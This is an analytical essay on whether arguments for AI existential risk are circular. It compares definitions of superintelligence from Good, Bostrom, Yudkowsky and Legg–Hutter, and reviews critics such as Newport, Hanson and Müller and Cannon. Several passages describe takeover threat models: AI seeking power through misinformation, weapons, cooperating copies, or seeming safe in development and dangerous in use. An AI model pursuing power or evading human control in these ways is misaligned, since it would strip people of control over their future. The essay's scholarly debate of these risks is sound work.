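# Does the case for AI risk assume its conclusion? The objection that "powerful AI would be powerful"

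## The argument under attack and the two complaints against it

Many researchers and philosophers worry that future artificial intelligence (AI) could take control of human affairs away from people, and keep it. The mathematician I. J. Good speculated about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, and the best-known book on the worry is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Since then, the worry has attracted a large literature and many critics.

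Some of those critics object that if the argument's defenders start from a system that outdoes people at everything that matters, the conclusion that it could defeat people seems to follow trivially. The slogan "powerful AI would be powerful" paraphrases this complaint and has no known author. Other critics, and often the same ones, think the defenders treat intelligence as a kind of magic, crediting future machines with extraordinary abilities without ever explaining how the machines would get them. Both objections concern what AI systems could do, not whether they would want to do harm, which is a separate dispute.

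### The chain of premises

In its shortest form the argument has four steps:

1. People will build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. Those systems may have goals that conflict with human goals.
3. Where the goals conflict, the systems' greater capability would let them prevail.
4. So people could lose control over their own future.

The distinction between capability and power is important here. Capability is what a system demonstrably does, or what someone claims it could do, on a stated kind of task. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including against opposition. The word "powerful" can refer to either, as in a powerful computer or a powerful finance minister, so a shift from one sense to the other is easy to miss. A superintelligence, in the usual sense, is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions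 vary and some include more.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for the journal *Philosophy Compass*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) reconstruct the argument as four questions. The first is why AI systems would seek power. They cite the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some subgoals, such as gathering resources or staying in operation, help with a wide variety of final goals. For example, a system whose only goal was to prove theorems could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. The second question is why a system that sought power would get it. The third is why that would lead to catastrophe, and here they point to conflict with humans over resources and influence. The fourth is why anyone would build such a system. Their answers are commercial and military competition, people who do not take the danger seriously, and systems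 that look safe in development but prove dangerous in use.

The argument relies on capability mainly to explain why the systems would get power. Bales and colleagues give three routes. In the first, a system has radically greater cognitive powers than the smartest humans and uses them to run misinformation campaigns, develop weapons or make money on the stock market. This route doesn't require a single quantity called "intelligence", only high capability at various tasks that are useful for gaining power, and they suggest "supercapability" as a better name. In the second, a large population of merely capable systems could acquire collective power if they cooperated, since software is easy to copy. In the third, people hand power over because the systems are useful, as when an army lets AI control its drones.

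Only the first of these routes starts from a mind far above the human level. In the other two, the power comes from copying or from human decisions, so the charge that the argument makes AI powerful by definition hardly applies to them. A critic can still doubt that the copies would cooperate or that armies would be so careless, but those are empirical doubts.

Bales and colleagues discuss whether such systems will exist under a separate heading, the singularity hypothesis, which holds that once AI systems can contribute to AI research, their capabilities will improve rapidly and recursively. They take the premises from the philosopher David Chalmers: there will be human-level AI; soon after it, AI that surpasses most humans; and soon after that, AI far above the human level. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning that a disaster, a shortage of resources or unwillingness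 could stop the process. Bales and colleagues judge that neither side has made a fully convincing case, and call the questions unsettled.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a longer version of the chain. It starts from the picture that "intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force" and has six premises, which Thorstad (2026) restates and labels in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build relevantly powerful AI agents (Possibility), and there will be strong incentives to do so (Incentives). Aligned agents, roughly those without goals or behaviour that people would find undesirable, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (Alignment Difficulty). Some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans (Power-Seeking), the problem will grow until humanity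 has lost all power (Disempowerment), and that will be an existential catastrophe (Catastrophe). The three versions correspond roughly as follows.

| Step in the chain | Question in Bales and colleagues | Premises in Carlsmith | Does it turn on capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will build far more capable systems | Why would anyone build them? (and the singularity hypothesis) | Possibility, Incentives | Yes |
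| The systems' goals may conflict with ours | Why would they seek power? | Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking | Mostly no |
| Their capability would let them prevail | Why would they get it? | Disempowerment | Yes |
| People could lose control | Why would that be a catastrophe? | Catastrophe | No |

Thorstad also criticizes the argument, but he objects to its claim about goals. He denies that its defenders have shown that AI agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. The complaints about circularity and magic concern the rows marked "yes".

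### True by definition

Patel (2026) makes the circularity complaint against his own definition of intelligence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, he recalls a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. His questioner replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that he had "basically defined intelligence as power". When he narrows the definition to skill with abstract concepts, he finds that the link to power largely disappears, since physicists do not run the world. He argues that a definition cannot establish that scientific ability brings power, though he does not deny that an AI system could seek it.

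"Circular" covers two different faults, however, and the reply to one of them is no reply to the other.

A tautology is a statement that is true by the meaning of its words alone. An example is "The tallest person in the room is taller than everyone else in it." Nobody can dispute this, but it gives no information about who is in the room or how tall they are.

An argument begs the question when it uses a premise that no one would accept without already accepting the conclusion. Whether an argument has this fault depends on the audience. Suppose a buyer doubts that a car dealer is honest, and the dealer answers that he has never lied to a customer. The answer may well be true, but it is useless to the buyer, who has exactly as much reason to doubt it as to doubt the dealer's honesty. An argument avoids the fault if a doubter has independent reason to accept its premises. Those premises can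 still contain the conclusion when taken together, as they do in every valid deduction.

A tautology cannot beg the question, because the doubter accepts it too, so it matters which of the two faults the critic has in mind. If "powerful" means the same thing both times in "powerful AI would be powerful", the sentence is a tautology, which is harmless but supports nothing by itself. If the first "powerful" refers to capability and the second to power, the sentence is a bridging premise, a claim about the world that a given level of capability is enough to give a given degree of power. That claim could be false, and a defender who asserts it to a doubter and offers only the definition in its support begs the question.

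How much argument each of the six premises needs depends partly on what "relevantly powerful" means in Possibility. Thorstad takes the question to be whether anyone could build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070. On that reading, the later premise, Disempowerment, needs little further argument about what the systems can do, but Possibility needs a great deal, since a machine that merely does well in examinations wouldn't establish it. On a less demanding reading, Possibility is easier to establish and Disempowerment needs more argument. Either way, someone has to argue that the systems would have this power, and a reader can check whether they have. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, in which Katja Grace sets out the standard case before listing its gaps, places this argument in the later step. It gives several reasons why badly motivated superhuman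 systems could take control, at least one of which must be true for the claim to hold.

The debate also requires distinguishing conditional claims from categorical ones. "If the river rises above the doorsill, water can get into the house" is conditional and close to trivial. "The river will rise above the doorsill this winter" is categorical. Supporting it takes rainfall records and a hydrologist, and it may still be wrong. A householder who dismissed the flood forecast because water above the doorsill is high water by definition would be wrongly concluding that the forecast is trivial because the conditional is.

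The same holds for AI. "If a system could outmanoeuvre all of humanity, it would win" is trivially true. Whether anyone will build such a system depends on engineering, money and time, and we can't settle that by pointing out that the conditional is trivial. Some other conditionals about AI are not trivial. "If a system did research better than the best scientists, it could overpower a government" could be false, because the condition covers only the system's research ability and not whether it would win a conflict.

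Carlsmith takes each premise as conditional on the ones before it, as Thorstad notes, though Thorstad himself restates them as flat assertions. In the conditional form, a reader can assign each premise a probability, given the earlier ones, and multiply. For illustration, six premises at 80 percent each give 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. An author can therefore think every premise likely and the conclusion unlikely, but still worth worrying about. Bales and colleagues report Carlsmith's own estimate of a catastrophe by 2070 as above 10 percent. If one of the six premises were a tautology, its probability would be 1, and the product would depend only on the other five.

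### The sleeping power of opium

An explanation can be as empty as a tautology. The stock example comes from Molière's comedy *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673). At the end of the play, a company of doctors examines a candidate for the profession, and one of them asks why opium makes people sleep. To the chorus's delight, the candidate replies in mock Latin that opium contains a *virtus dormitiva*, a sleep-inducing power, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy.

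*La vertu dormitive de l'opium* (2012), a French essay on the joke, locates the fault in attributing to something a power that one can describe only by its result. Such jokes were popular in the seventeenth century, and Pascal made fun of the opening power of the key and the pulling power of the hook. The candidate's answer doesn't help anyone work out how large a dose a patient needs or which other plants would have the same effect, because it contains only the fact that he set out to explain. "The system would win because it is superintelligent" is just as empty if "superintelligent" means only "such as to win".

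Philosophers have judged the candidate's answer less harshly than Molière did. The essay observes that Pascal, though he mocked such answers, was far from opposed to the notion of causal powers. The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce went further, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Peirce on Dormitive Virtue* (2009). He agrees that "dormitive virtue" is no explanation but still calls it sound doctrine, "namely that something in opium must explain the facts observed." Someone who says that opium has a sleeping power has at least placed the cause in the drug, rather than in the patient's expectations or the hour of the night, and has given others a name for what to look for. The cause turned out to be morphine. Peirce thought that turning a description into a noun in this way was essential to almost every really helpful step in mathematics, and Legg (1999), in *Extension, intension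 and dormitive virtue*, presents it as Peirce's account of a crucial, largely unnoticed step in much working inference.

Peirce's defence helps the AI argument when the argument is about systems that exist. If a program beats every human at Go, something in the program accounts for it, and "it is very good at Go" is a fair label for a cause that researchers can study. But the defence rests on *observed* facts. Everyone in Molière's audience knew that opium made people sleep, and the candidate failed only to say why. No one has observed a superintelligence taking control from humanity. A defender who cites a hypothetical system's power to do so has labelled the cause of an event that has not happened, and must still give a reason to expect it.

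### Asserted without a route

The second complaint is that the argument makes large claims about the world without explaining how they would come true. A critic can make this complaint without thinking that the argument is true by definition. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, has compared this way of talking about future AI to talk of magic. The missing explanation can be of two kinds.

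One complaint is that the argument doesn't explain how the abilities would come to exist. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport made it in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, after hearing an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Newport objects that Yudkowsky went straight to why superintelligent machines would be bad news and never argued that anyone would succeed in building them. He compares Yudkowsky to a speaker at a bioethics conference who lectures for an hour on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why he thought anyone was about to clone one. The usual answer is that a slightly superhuman AI would build a better one, which would build a better one still, and so on. Newport writes that "AI is not magic" and calls this answer a sleight of hand that lets people avoid explaining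 anything.

Newport attributes this to a shift from conditional to categorical claims. He says that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others spent years asking what would happen *if* a rogue superintelligence existed, and that after the release of ChatGPT many of them began to ask what would happen *when* it did, although the earlier work had only addressed the "if". His logic is right, because studying what would follow from a condition doesn't make the condition more likely to be met.

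That does not make the work on the conditional pointless. A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models replied in the comments that besides "if" and "when" there is also "might". If tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, a talk about fences would be sensible even if they mostly disagreed about how soon they would succeed. People plan for retirement and for wars that may never come. The researcher's reply seems to me a good one to the view that nobody should discuss superintelligence yet, but it does not meet Newport's demand for evidence, because someone still has to estimate how likely superintelligence is.

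The argument can also leave out how an AI would use its abilities. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the blog Nintil, finds that writers on AI safety have produced a great deal on what general-purpose AI is, when it may arrive and why it may not do as it is told, but comparatively little on the specific scenarios that end in catastrophe. According to the essay, they often assert this last part without much detail, and point to capabilities such as advanced nanotechnology or recursive self-improvement to explain why an AI would take over. This complaint is about the third step in the chain, while Newport's is about the first. A complete answer to one would not answer the other, since a laboratory could publish a convincing plan for building a superintelligence without showing what it could do to an army.

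People conflate the circularity and magic complaints because both accuse the defender of offering a word instead of a reason. Taken strictly, though, they cannot both be true of the same sentence, because a tautology needs no mechanism. Answering one complaint can also invite the other. The defender can avoid circularity by describing the system only in terms of tasks, such as writing software or designing experiments, without mentioning who would win a conflict. The critic will then ask how the ability to do those tasks would lead to conquest. If the defender replies that "superintelligent" partly means able to prevail over people, the argument becomes circular again, like the claim by Molière's candidate that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

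## Whether the definition of superintelligence already contains the conclusion

Some authors define superintelligence by how well a machine does intellectual work compared with people. Others define intelligence as success in reaching goals, which is much closer to power. With a definition closer to power, a defender of the argument has to add less to reach the conclusion, but showing that any machine will ever meet the definition is harder.

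### From Good to Yudkowsky

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) opens with Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This compares the machine with one man at a time, and only at intellectual work. It doesn't mention goals, resources or opponents, so a machine could satisfy the definition and still lose to several billion people who controlled its electricity. Good inferred from the definition that the machine could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Yudkowsky, in *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), thinks such a machine would be enough to set off an explosion, but that this starting point is probably much too strong, because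 a far weaker system might be enough too.

In 2014, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He leaves open how it works and whether it is conscious. What this definition implies depends heavily on what counts as a domain of interest. If military planning, persuasion and fraud count, a superintelligence is by definition much better than any human at planning a coup. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the coup would succeed, because even the best plan may need soldiers to carry it out.

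*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a superintelligent machine must also have general intelligence, meaning intelligence in every intellectual domain. A machine with no ability in literary criticism, for example, would not qualify but could still be dangerous.

Yudkowsky has long described intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains. He means the ability to steer events towards outcomes one ranks highly, in unfamiliar fields as well as familiar ones, without using a lot of resources. In essays from 2008 he measures the strength of an optimizing process by how small a fraction of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one it produced. If that fraction is one in 1,024, the process has exerted ten bits of optimization, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. An observer can apply this measure to a chess master without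 knowing the master's next move. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Müller and Cannon also quote, likewise calls an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived.

Definitions in terms of goals come close to defining power. This is easiest to see in the one that was worked out mathematically.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

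The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". According to Müller and Cannon, Legg and Hutter distilled this from more than 70 earlier definitions. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) then turns it into a formula.

Legg and Hutter's "Universal Intelligence" describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, so whoever designs the environment sets the agent's goal by deciding what earns a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which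 wins half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

Success at one game is not enough. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer built to play the game, would be useless without human help. They therefore count every environment that a computer could in principle describe. There are infinitely many of these, so an equal weighting is impossible, and they give simpler environments more weight. Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The result is:

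Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
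- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of all those weighted rewards.

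Nobody can calculate this number exactly for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an arbitrary environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg (2011) describes it as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the value but nobody can be sure it has reached it. He says this makes a practical test hard to build. An earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, relates the measure to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proved optimal in this setting.

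The formula differs from a definition of power in several ways, although it scores agents only on their success. Every agent starts each environment from the same position, so an agent gets no credit for having inherited a fortune or won an election. Patel's questioner could rank Donald Trump first in intelligence because a president achieves a great deal, but much of that comes with the office, and the formula would give every agent the same office.

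Expected success is also different from actual success. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. After twelve rounds any intelligent player has learned to say yes, but in the thirteenth round the man will shoot a player who says it. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, because it was most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

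The weighting matters most for the argument about AI, because our world is very complicated. If the shortest program for an environment containing Earth and its governments were a million bits long, for example, that environment's weight would be 2^(−1,000,000), which is practically zero. An agent that always got its way on Earth could therefore have almost the same score as one that never did. We can reasonably expect an agent that does well in a vast range of simpler environments to do well here too, but that is an inference about the world and doesn't follow from the formula.

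| Author | What the definition measures | Does it include reaching goals? | What a defender must still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | One machine against any one person, in all intellectual activities | No | That intellectual superiority outweighs numbers, resources and position |
| Bostrom | An intellect against humans, in virtually all domains of interest | Only if the domains include practical ones such as strategy | That better performance in those domains is enough to win |
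| Yudkowsky | How far a process steers events towards its preferences, for the resources it uses | Yes | That a system will have enough of this ability to overcome human opposition |
| Legg and Hutter | Expected reward over all computable environments, with simple ones counting most | Yes | That a high total carries over to the world we live in |

None of the four definitions strictly contains the claim that a superintelligence would defeat humanity. A careless reader can still read that claim into any of them, and some defenders of the case for AI risk do so when they describe a superintelligence as something people could not possibly resist.

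### Running the argument twice

If "superintelligence" means a system able to outcompete humanity, the claim that a superintelligence would win a contest with humanity is true by definition, and a critic who calls it a tautology is right. The case for AI risk then depends on the claim that someone will build such a system. To support that claim, a defender has to forecast power directly, which means arguing about armies, money, computer security and the people who guard power stations, as well as about software.

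If "superintelligence" instead means a system that scores far above the best people on a list of cognitive tasks, such as programming, mathematics, chemistry and translation, the forecast becomes much easier to support. Researchers can measure performance on those tasks from year to year and argue about whether the trend will continue. But the claim that the system would win is then a bridging premise, and it could be false. Control of a country may depend on abilities that aren't on the list, or on things that aren't abilities at all, like the loyalty of officers or the ownership of land. People would also have AI systems of their own and might use them to defend themselves.

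A defender can make the bridging premise more plausible by adding abilities to the definition of superintelligence. If the definition includes deception, negotiation, logistics and the command of troops, a system that far exceeds everyone at all of them looks very dangerous. But the defender must then forecast that AI will gain all of these abilities, and good scores in mathematics are weak evidence that a machine will soon excel at commanding troops. No definition makes both the forecast and the bridging premise easy to defend, although some balance the difficulty more evenly between them.

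The argument goes wrong when it takes the easy half of each version:

1. AI systems are overtaking people at one cognitive task after another, so superintelligence is coming.
2. A superintelligence could outmanoeuvre all of humanity.
3. So a system that can outmanoeuvre all of humanity is coming.

The first premise is a reasonable forecast if "superintelligence" refers to scores, and the second is a truism if it refers to winning. But the premises can only be combined if the word means the same thing in both. Using it in two senses is called equivocation, and a reader can expose it by replacing "superintelligence" with its definition in each premise. The premises then become "systems that score far above people on these tasks are coming" and "a system that could outmanoeuvre humanity could outmanoeuvre humanity", which together do not imply the conclusion.

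A defender can repair the argument by adding the missing step, that systems with such scores could outmanoeuvre people, and giving reasons for it. The argument as stated is flawed, but that doesn't show its conclusion is false. The mistake is easy to make with Bostrom's definition because readers can take "domains of interest" to mean school subjects in one chapter and statecraft in another.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar criticism of arguments about AI goals. It accuses writers on AI risk of a "switcheroo" in which they defend the modest claim that a highly intelligent machine could in theory have almost any motive, and then write as if they had shown that hostile machines are likely.

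### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon also accuse the standard argument of equivocation, but they distinguish the two senses differently. They reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first, the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

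Müller and Cannon think each premise is true, but in a different sense of "intelligence". The singularity claim needs general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. The orthogonality thesis needs only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. But a being with general intelligence could also think about its ends, as people do, and might give up a bad one. The argument is invalid if its premises use the word in different senses, and Müller and Cannon argue that one of the premises is false if they use it in the same sense.

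Müller and Cannon's argument mostly concerns what AI systems would want, but they also address capability by asking whether instrumental intelligence alone could threaten anyone. The board game programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero already play far better than people, and no one fears that they will take over. A chess program has no information about anything beyond its 64 squares, not even what the pieces look like. To become dangerous, it would have to consider options outside the game, such as bribing its opponent or seizing the electricity supply. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They argue that a machine able to reconsider its problem as broadly as a general does could also question whether winning at Go matters so much.

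Whether or not that last step holds, the example is a good reason to distrust short lists of tasks, because a program can be superhuman at the only task on its list and have no power at all. The singularity claim also combines a forecast ("is a realistic prospect") with the bridging premise ("would be out of human control"), the two things that most need to be kept separate in the argument. Müller and Cannon grant both without much discussion. When they asked for comments on the paper online, a reader objected that most people who worry about AI think only that a superintelligence *could* escape control. Müller and Cannon replied that they had meant it definitely would, but conceded that the argument might not require such a strong claim.

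The mathematician Olle Häggström responded the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. A superintelligent Go player could think about promises and human suffering, but they wouldn't move it if it cared only about winning at Go. Müller and Cannon had asked why such a machine couldn't conclude that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström replies that the conclusion would be false if "utility" means games won, and that a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe false things. The machine would also judge any proposal to change its goal by the goal it already had. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible would consider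 whether caring about ecosystems instead would produce more paperclips, and would usually find that it wouldn't.

Häggström allows one large exception, which is that there may be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then be compelled to act on. He admits that if there are, most of his reasoning about goals fails, and his appeal to a machine with a fixed goal has "a bit of circularity to it", because he has assumed that such machines are possible. He doubts that morality is like that but isn't certain, so he treats the possibility as lowering the risk without removing it.

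This is a strong reply on goals, but it does less to support the claim about capability. Häggström writes that a sufficiently high level of instrumental intelligence is what a machine would need to fill the world with paperclips, because "achieving goals is exactly what instrumental intelligence is defined to be good at." If "sufficiently high" means high enough to succeed, this is true by definition and doesn't tell us which machines would succeed. Similarly, his Go player can think about anything that people can think about because he has assumed that it is superintelligent. That assumption is fair in a reply to critics who had called the argument invalid, since validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are true. But the reply doesn't explain how a program that plays Go would become able to rob a bank.

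### Hanson's theory of "betterness"

Even a definition that keeps to cognitive tasks assumes that it makes sense to talk about a machine becoming better at all of them together. The economist Robin Hanson attacked this assumption in his short 2011 essay *The Betterness Explosion*. He imagines someone who discovers the basics of a grand theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer, sexier and better organized, and then to improve the theory itself. After a few rounds, the discoverer can start a better business, win elections or build a better army. Before long he may rule the world, so it would seem very important that he be a nice person.

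Hanson expects his readers to find this silly, and says that people who fear an intelligence explosion believe something very similar. He thinks they use "intelligence" to mean little more than mental betterness. When we call a person or a company intelligent, we mean that it has "a great many useful capabilities, not some particular specific capability". Making something smarter in general requires improving a wide range of those capabilities, and Hanson thinks there is usually no quick way to do that. He grants that a drugged person who can hardly think will improve at almost everything when the drug wears off, but that only removes an obstacle.

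Hanson had made a similar point about tools in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He argued that most tools become effective through thousands of small insights that a large community of builders and users accumulates, and that a few brilliant ideas are not enough. In *The Betterness Explosion*, he wanted clearer signs that a powerful theory of intelligence existed before he took the fear seriously, though he didn't say such a theory was impossible.

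Hanson disputes the forecast. If he is right, "more intelligent" summarizes many separate achievements, and a defender can't treat it as a single thing that a machine might suddenly have more of. A machine could still surpass people at all of them, but each might need its own work. Readers also objected to the essay's comparison, saying that nothing in common makes a better cup of tea and a better car, whereas one mechanism might well underlie many kinds of thinking. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander later offered evidence that one does.

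Alexander (2023), in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, starts with the example of physical strength. We can say that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother without a theory of pure Strength. He would beat her at lifting weights, boxing and wrestling, and we can say "stronger" instead of listing every contest because these abilities go together. People with strong arms, for example, tend to have strong legs. The word is less useful for comparing Tyson with Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win a fight and the other might lift more.

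Alexander argues that intelligence works the same way. He gives a correlation of 0.72 between scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, the American college entrance test, on a scale where 1 means that two things always rise and fall together and 0 means that they are unrelated. That is close to the 0.76 correlation between the strength of a person's grip in one hand and in the other. He also mentions that Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test. Alexander thinks it is right to be amazed both that the best chess player in the world scored no higher and that a man selected purely for chess scored in about the top one percent.

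These figures show that "more intelligent" can mean something definite without implying that a person is better at everything. A correlation of 0.72 means that one score accounts for about half the variation in the other (0.72² is 0.52), so there can still be many brilliant writers who can't do mathematics. But the figures are weak evidence about machines. Alexander himself attributes the human correlations partly to schooling, childhood nutrition and exposure to lead, which don't affect computer programs.

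His evidence from AI is better. For years, he writes, experts expected progress to come from specialists who would work out how language or vision functions and program it in. OpenAI instead gave a large neural network more computation and training data, and GPT-4, its newest model when he wrote, did better than GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT. The computer scientist Richard Sutton calls this pattern, in which general methods with more computing power keep outperforming clever attempts to build in understanding, the bitter lesson. If one change to a system can raise its scores in many subjects at once, Hanson was wrong to suggest that such improvements come only from removing an obstacle. Chalmers relies on a similar idea when he argues that an increase in one capacity could raise others too.

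It is still unclear which abilities belong to the bundle. Alexander's figures link performance on one test to performance on another, and GPT-4 succeeded at cognitive tasks. Neither shows that the ability to take and hold power rises with the other abilities. Alexander doesn't claim that it does, or even that an intelligence explosion will happen. He claims only that the idea of an intelligence explosion is coherent, and compares it to a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it. Someone strong enough to open the box can use the steroids to become stronger.

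### Machines larger than people

At the end of his essay, Alexander describes superintelligent machines as "no philosophically different than machines that are very very big". *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a joke paper dated 1 April, was built on the same comparison six years earlier. It gives seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human being.

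All seven proofs imitate familiar objections to machine intelligence. The first is that engineers will never build anything as large as an adult human, because biologists can't fully explain how a fertilized egg grows into one. The second is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, since it might refer to height, weight, volume or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. The third is that humans already have universal largeness, because they can stand on chairs or put on thick sweaters. The fourth is that the fear of large machines must be mistaken, because it comes from our ancestors' fear of large rivals. The fifth is that a machine and a human together will always be larger than the machine alone, and the sixth is that no machine could be large in the sense in which a person is larger than life. The seventh uses quantum mechanics and Gödel's incompleteness theorem,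 but leaves out the last steps to its conclusion as too technical to include.

The parody is a good answer to arguments of this form against the possibility of superhuman AI. People can build things they do not understand, as they do with neural networks. A vague word can still have clear cases. A crane, for example, is larger than a man on any sensible measure. A belief's origin does not settle whether it is true. And even if a human with a machine may outdo the machine alone, the machine could still outdo the human.

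The parody does not refute Hanson's objection, because he did not say that broad superiority was impossible or meaningless. Anyone can make a machine larger by adding material, and the dispute is over whether something equally simple works for intelligence. The larger models that Alexander describes suggest that it may, but the parody alone could not show this. The joke works because readers have seen cranes and so know that very large machines exist. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so readers can recognize a bad proof that it is impossible without knowing whether the conclusion is false. Garfinkel and colleagues also take no position on timing. They remark in a footnote that many of the academics who worry about supersized machines accept that such machines are unlikely to arrive soon, and merely think it worth preparing for distant or improbable events.

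The parody does not support the bridging premise either. Machines larger than people have existed for centuries, and their size has not given them control of anything. A large container ship, fully loaded, is more than a million times heavier than its captain and still goes where the captain steers it. Intelligence may be different, since steering is itself a use of intelligence, but a defender needs to argue for that separately, because the comparison with size does not show it.

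## Predicting who will win without knowing how

When critics ask how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, defenders often answer that nobody can say, but that they can predict the outcome without knowing the method. People regularly predict who will win a contest without knowing what the winner will do. Yudkowsky set out this reply in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), an essay about Kasparov's chess.

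### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

Yudkowsky can't predict Kasparov's moves, and he wonders whether his belief that Kasparov is a brilliant player is therefore just ignorance. He imagines a game between Kasparov and Mr. G, an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their play, so he would predict the same move, the best one he could find, whichever of them was about to play. He concludes that his belief that Kasparov is better is about how the game will end. He puts most of his probability on a win for Kasparov, rather than a draw or a win for Mr. G, and the more he puts on that win, the better a player he takes Kasparov to be.

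That group includes a huge number of final positions, so the prediction is vague, but it still rules out some outcomes. If Mr. G won eight games out of ten, Yudkowsky would have to admit a mistake. "Kasparov is the better player" is therefore not a tautology, even though it leaves out how he will win.

In the essay's other example, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and made different turns. He contrasts this with a precise model of the solar system, which one has to run forward step by step. The passenger needs to know only that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. Without that knowledge, a passenger in a stranger's car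 could not predict the destination.

### Vinge's point

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the same limit when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. In the passage that opens *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, he recalls that the editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't write down the plans of a character much cleverer than himself, because he would have to think of them first.

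Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that a person could in theory predict the moves exactly by working through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. This is true, but the calculation would take far too long, so the principle is about what someone can predict in the time available.

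Vinge concluded that extrapolation breaks down once minds greater than ours exist, and that the world then passes beyond our understanding. A critic could use this against the defenders, since their forecast that the machines will win is also an extrapolation. Arbital explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own. It argues that as a program gets stronger, we become more sure of the result even though we are less sure of its next move.

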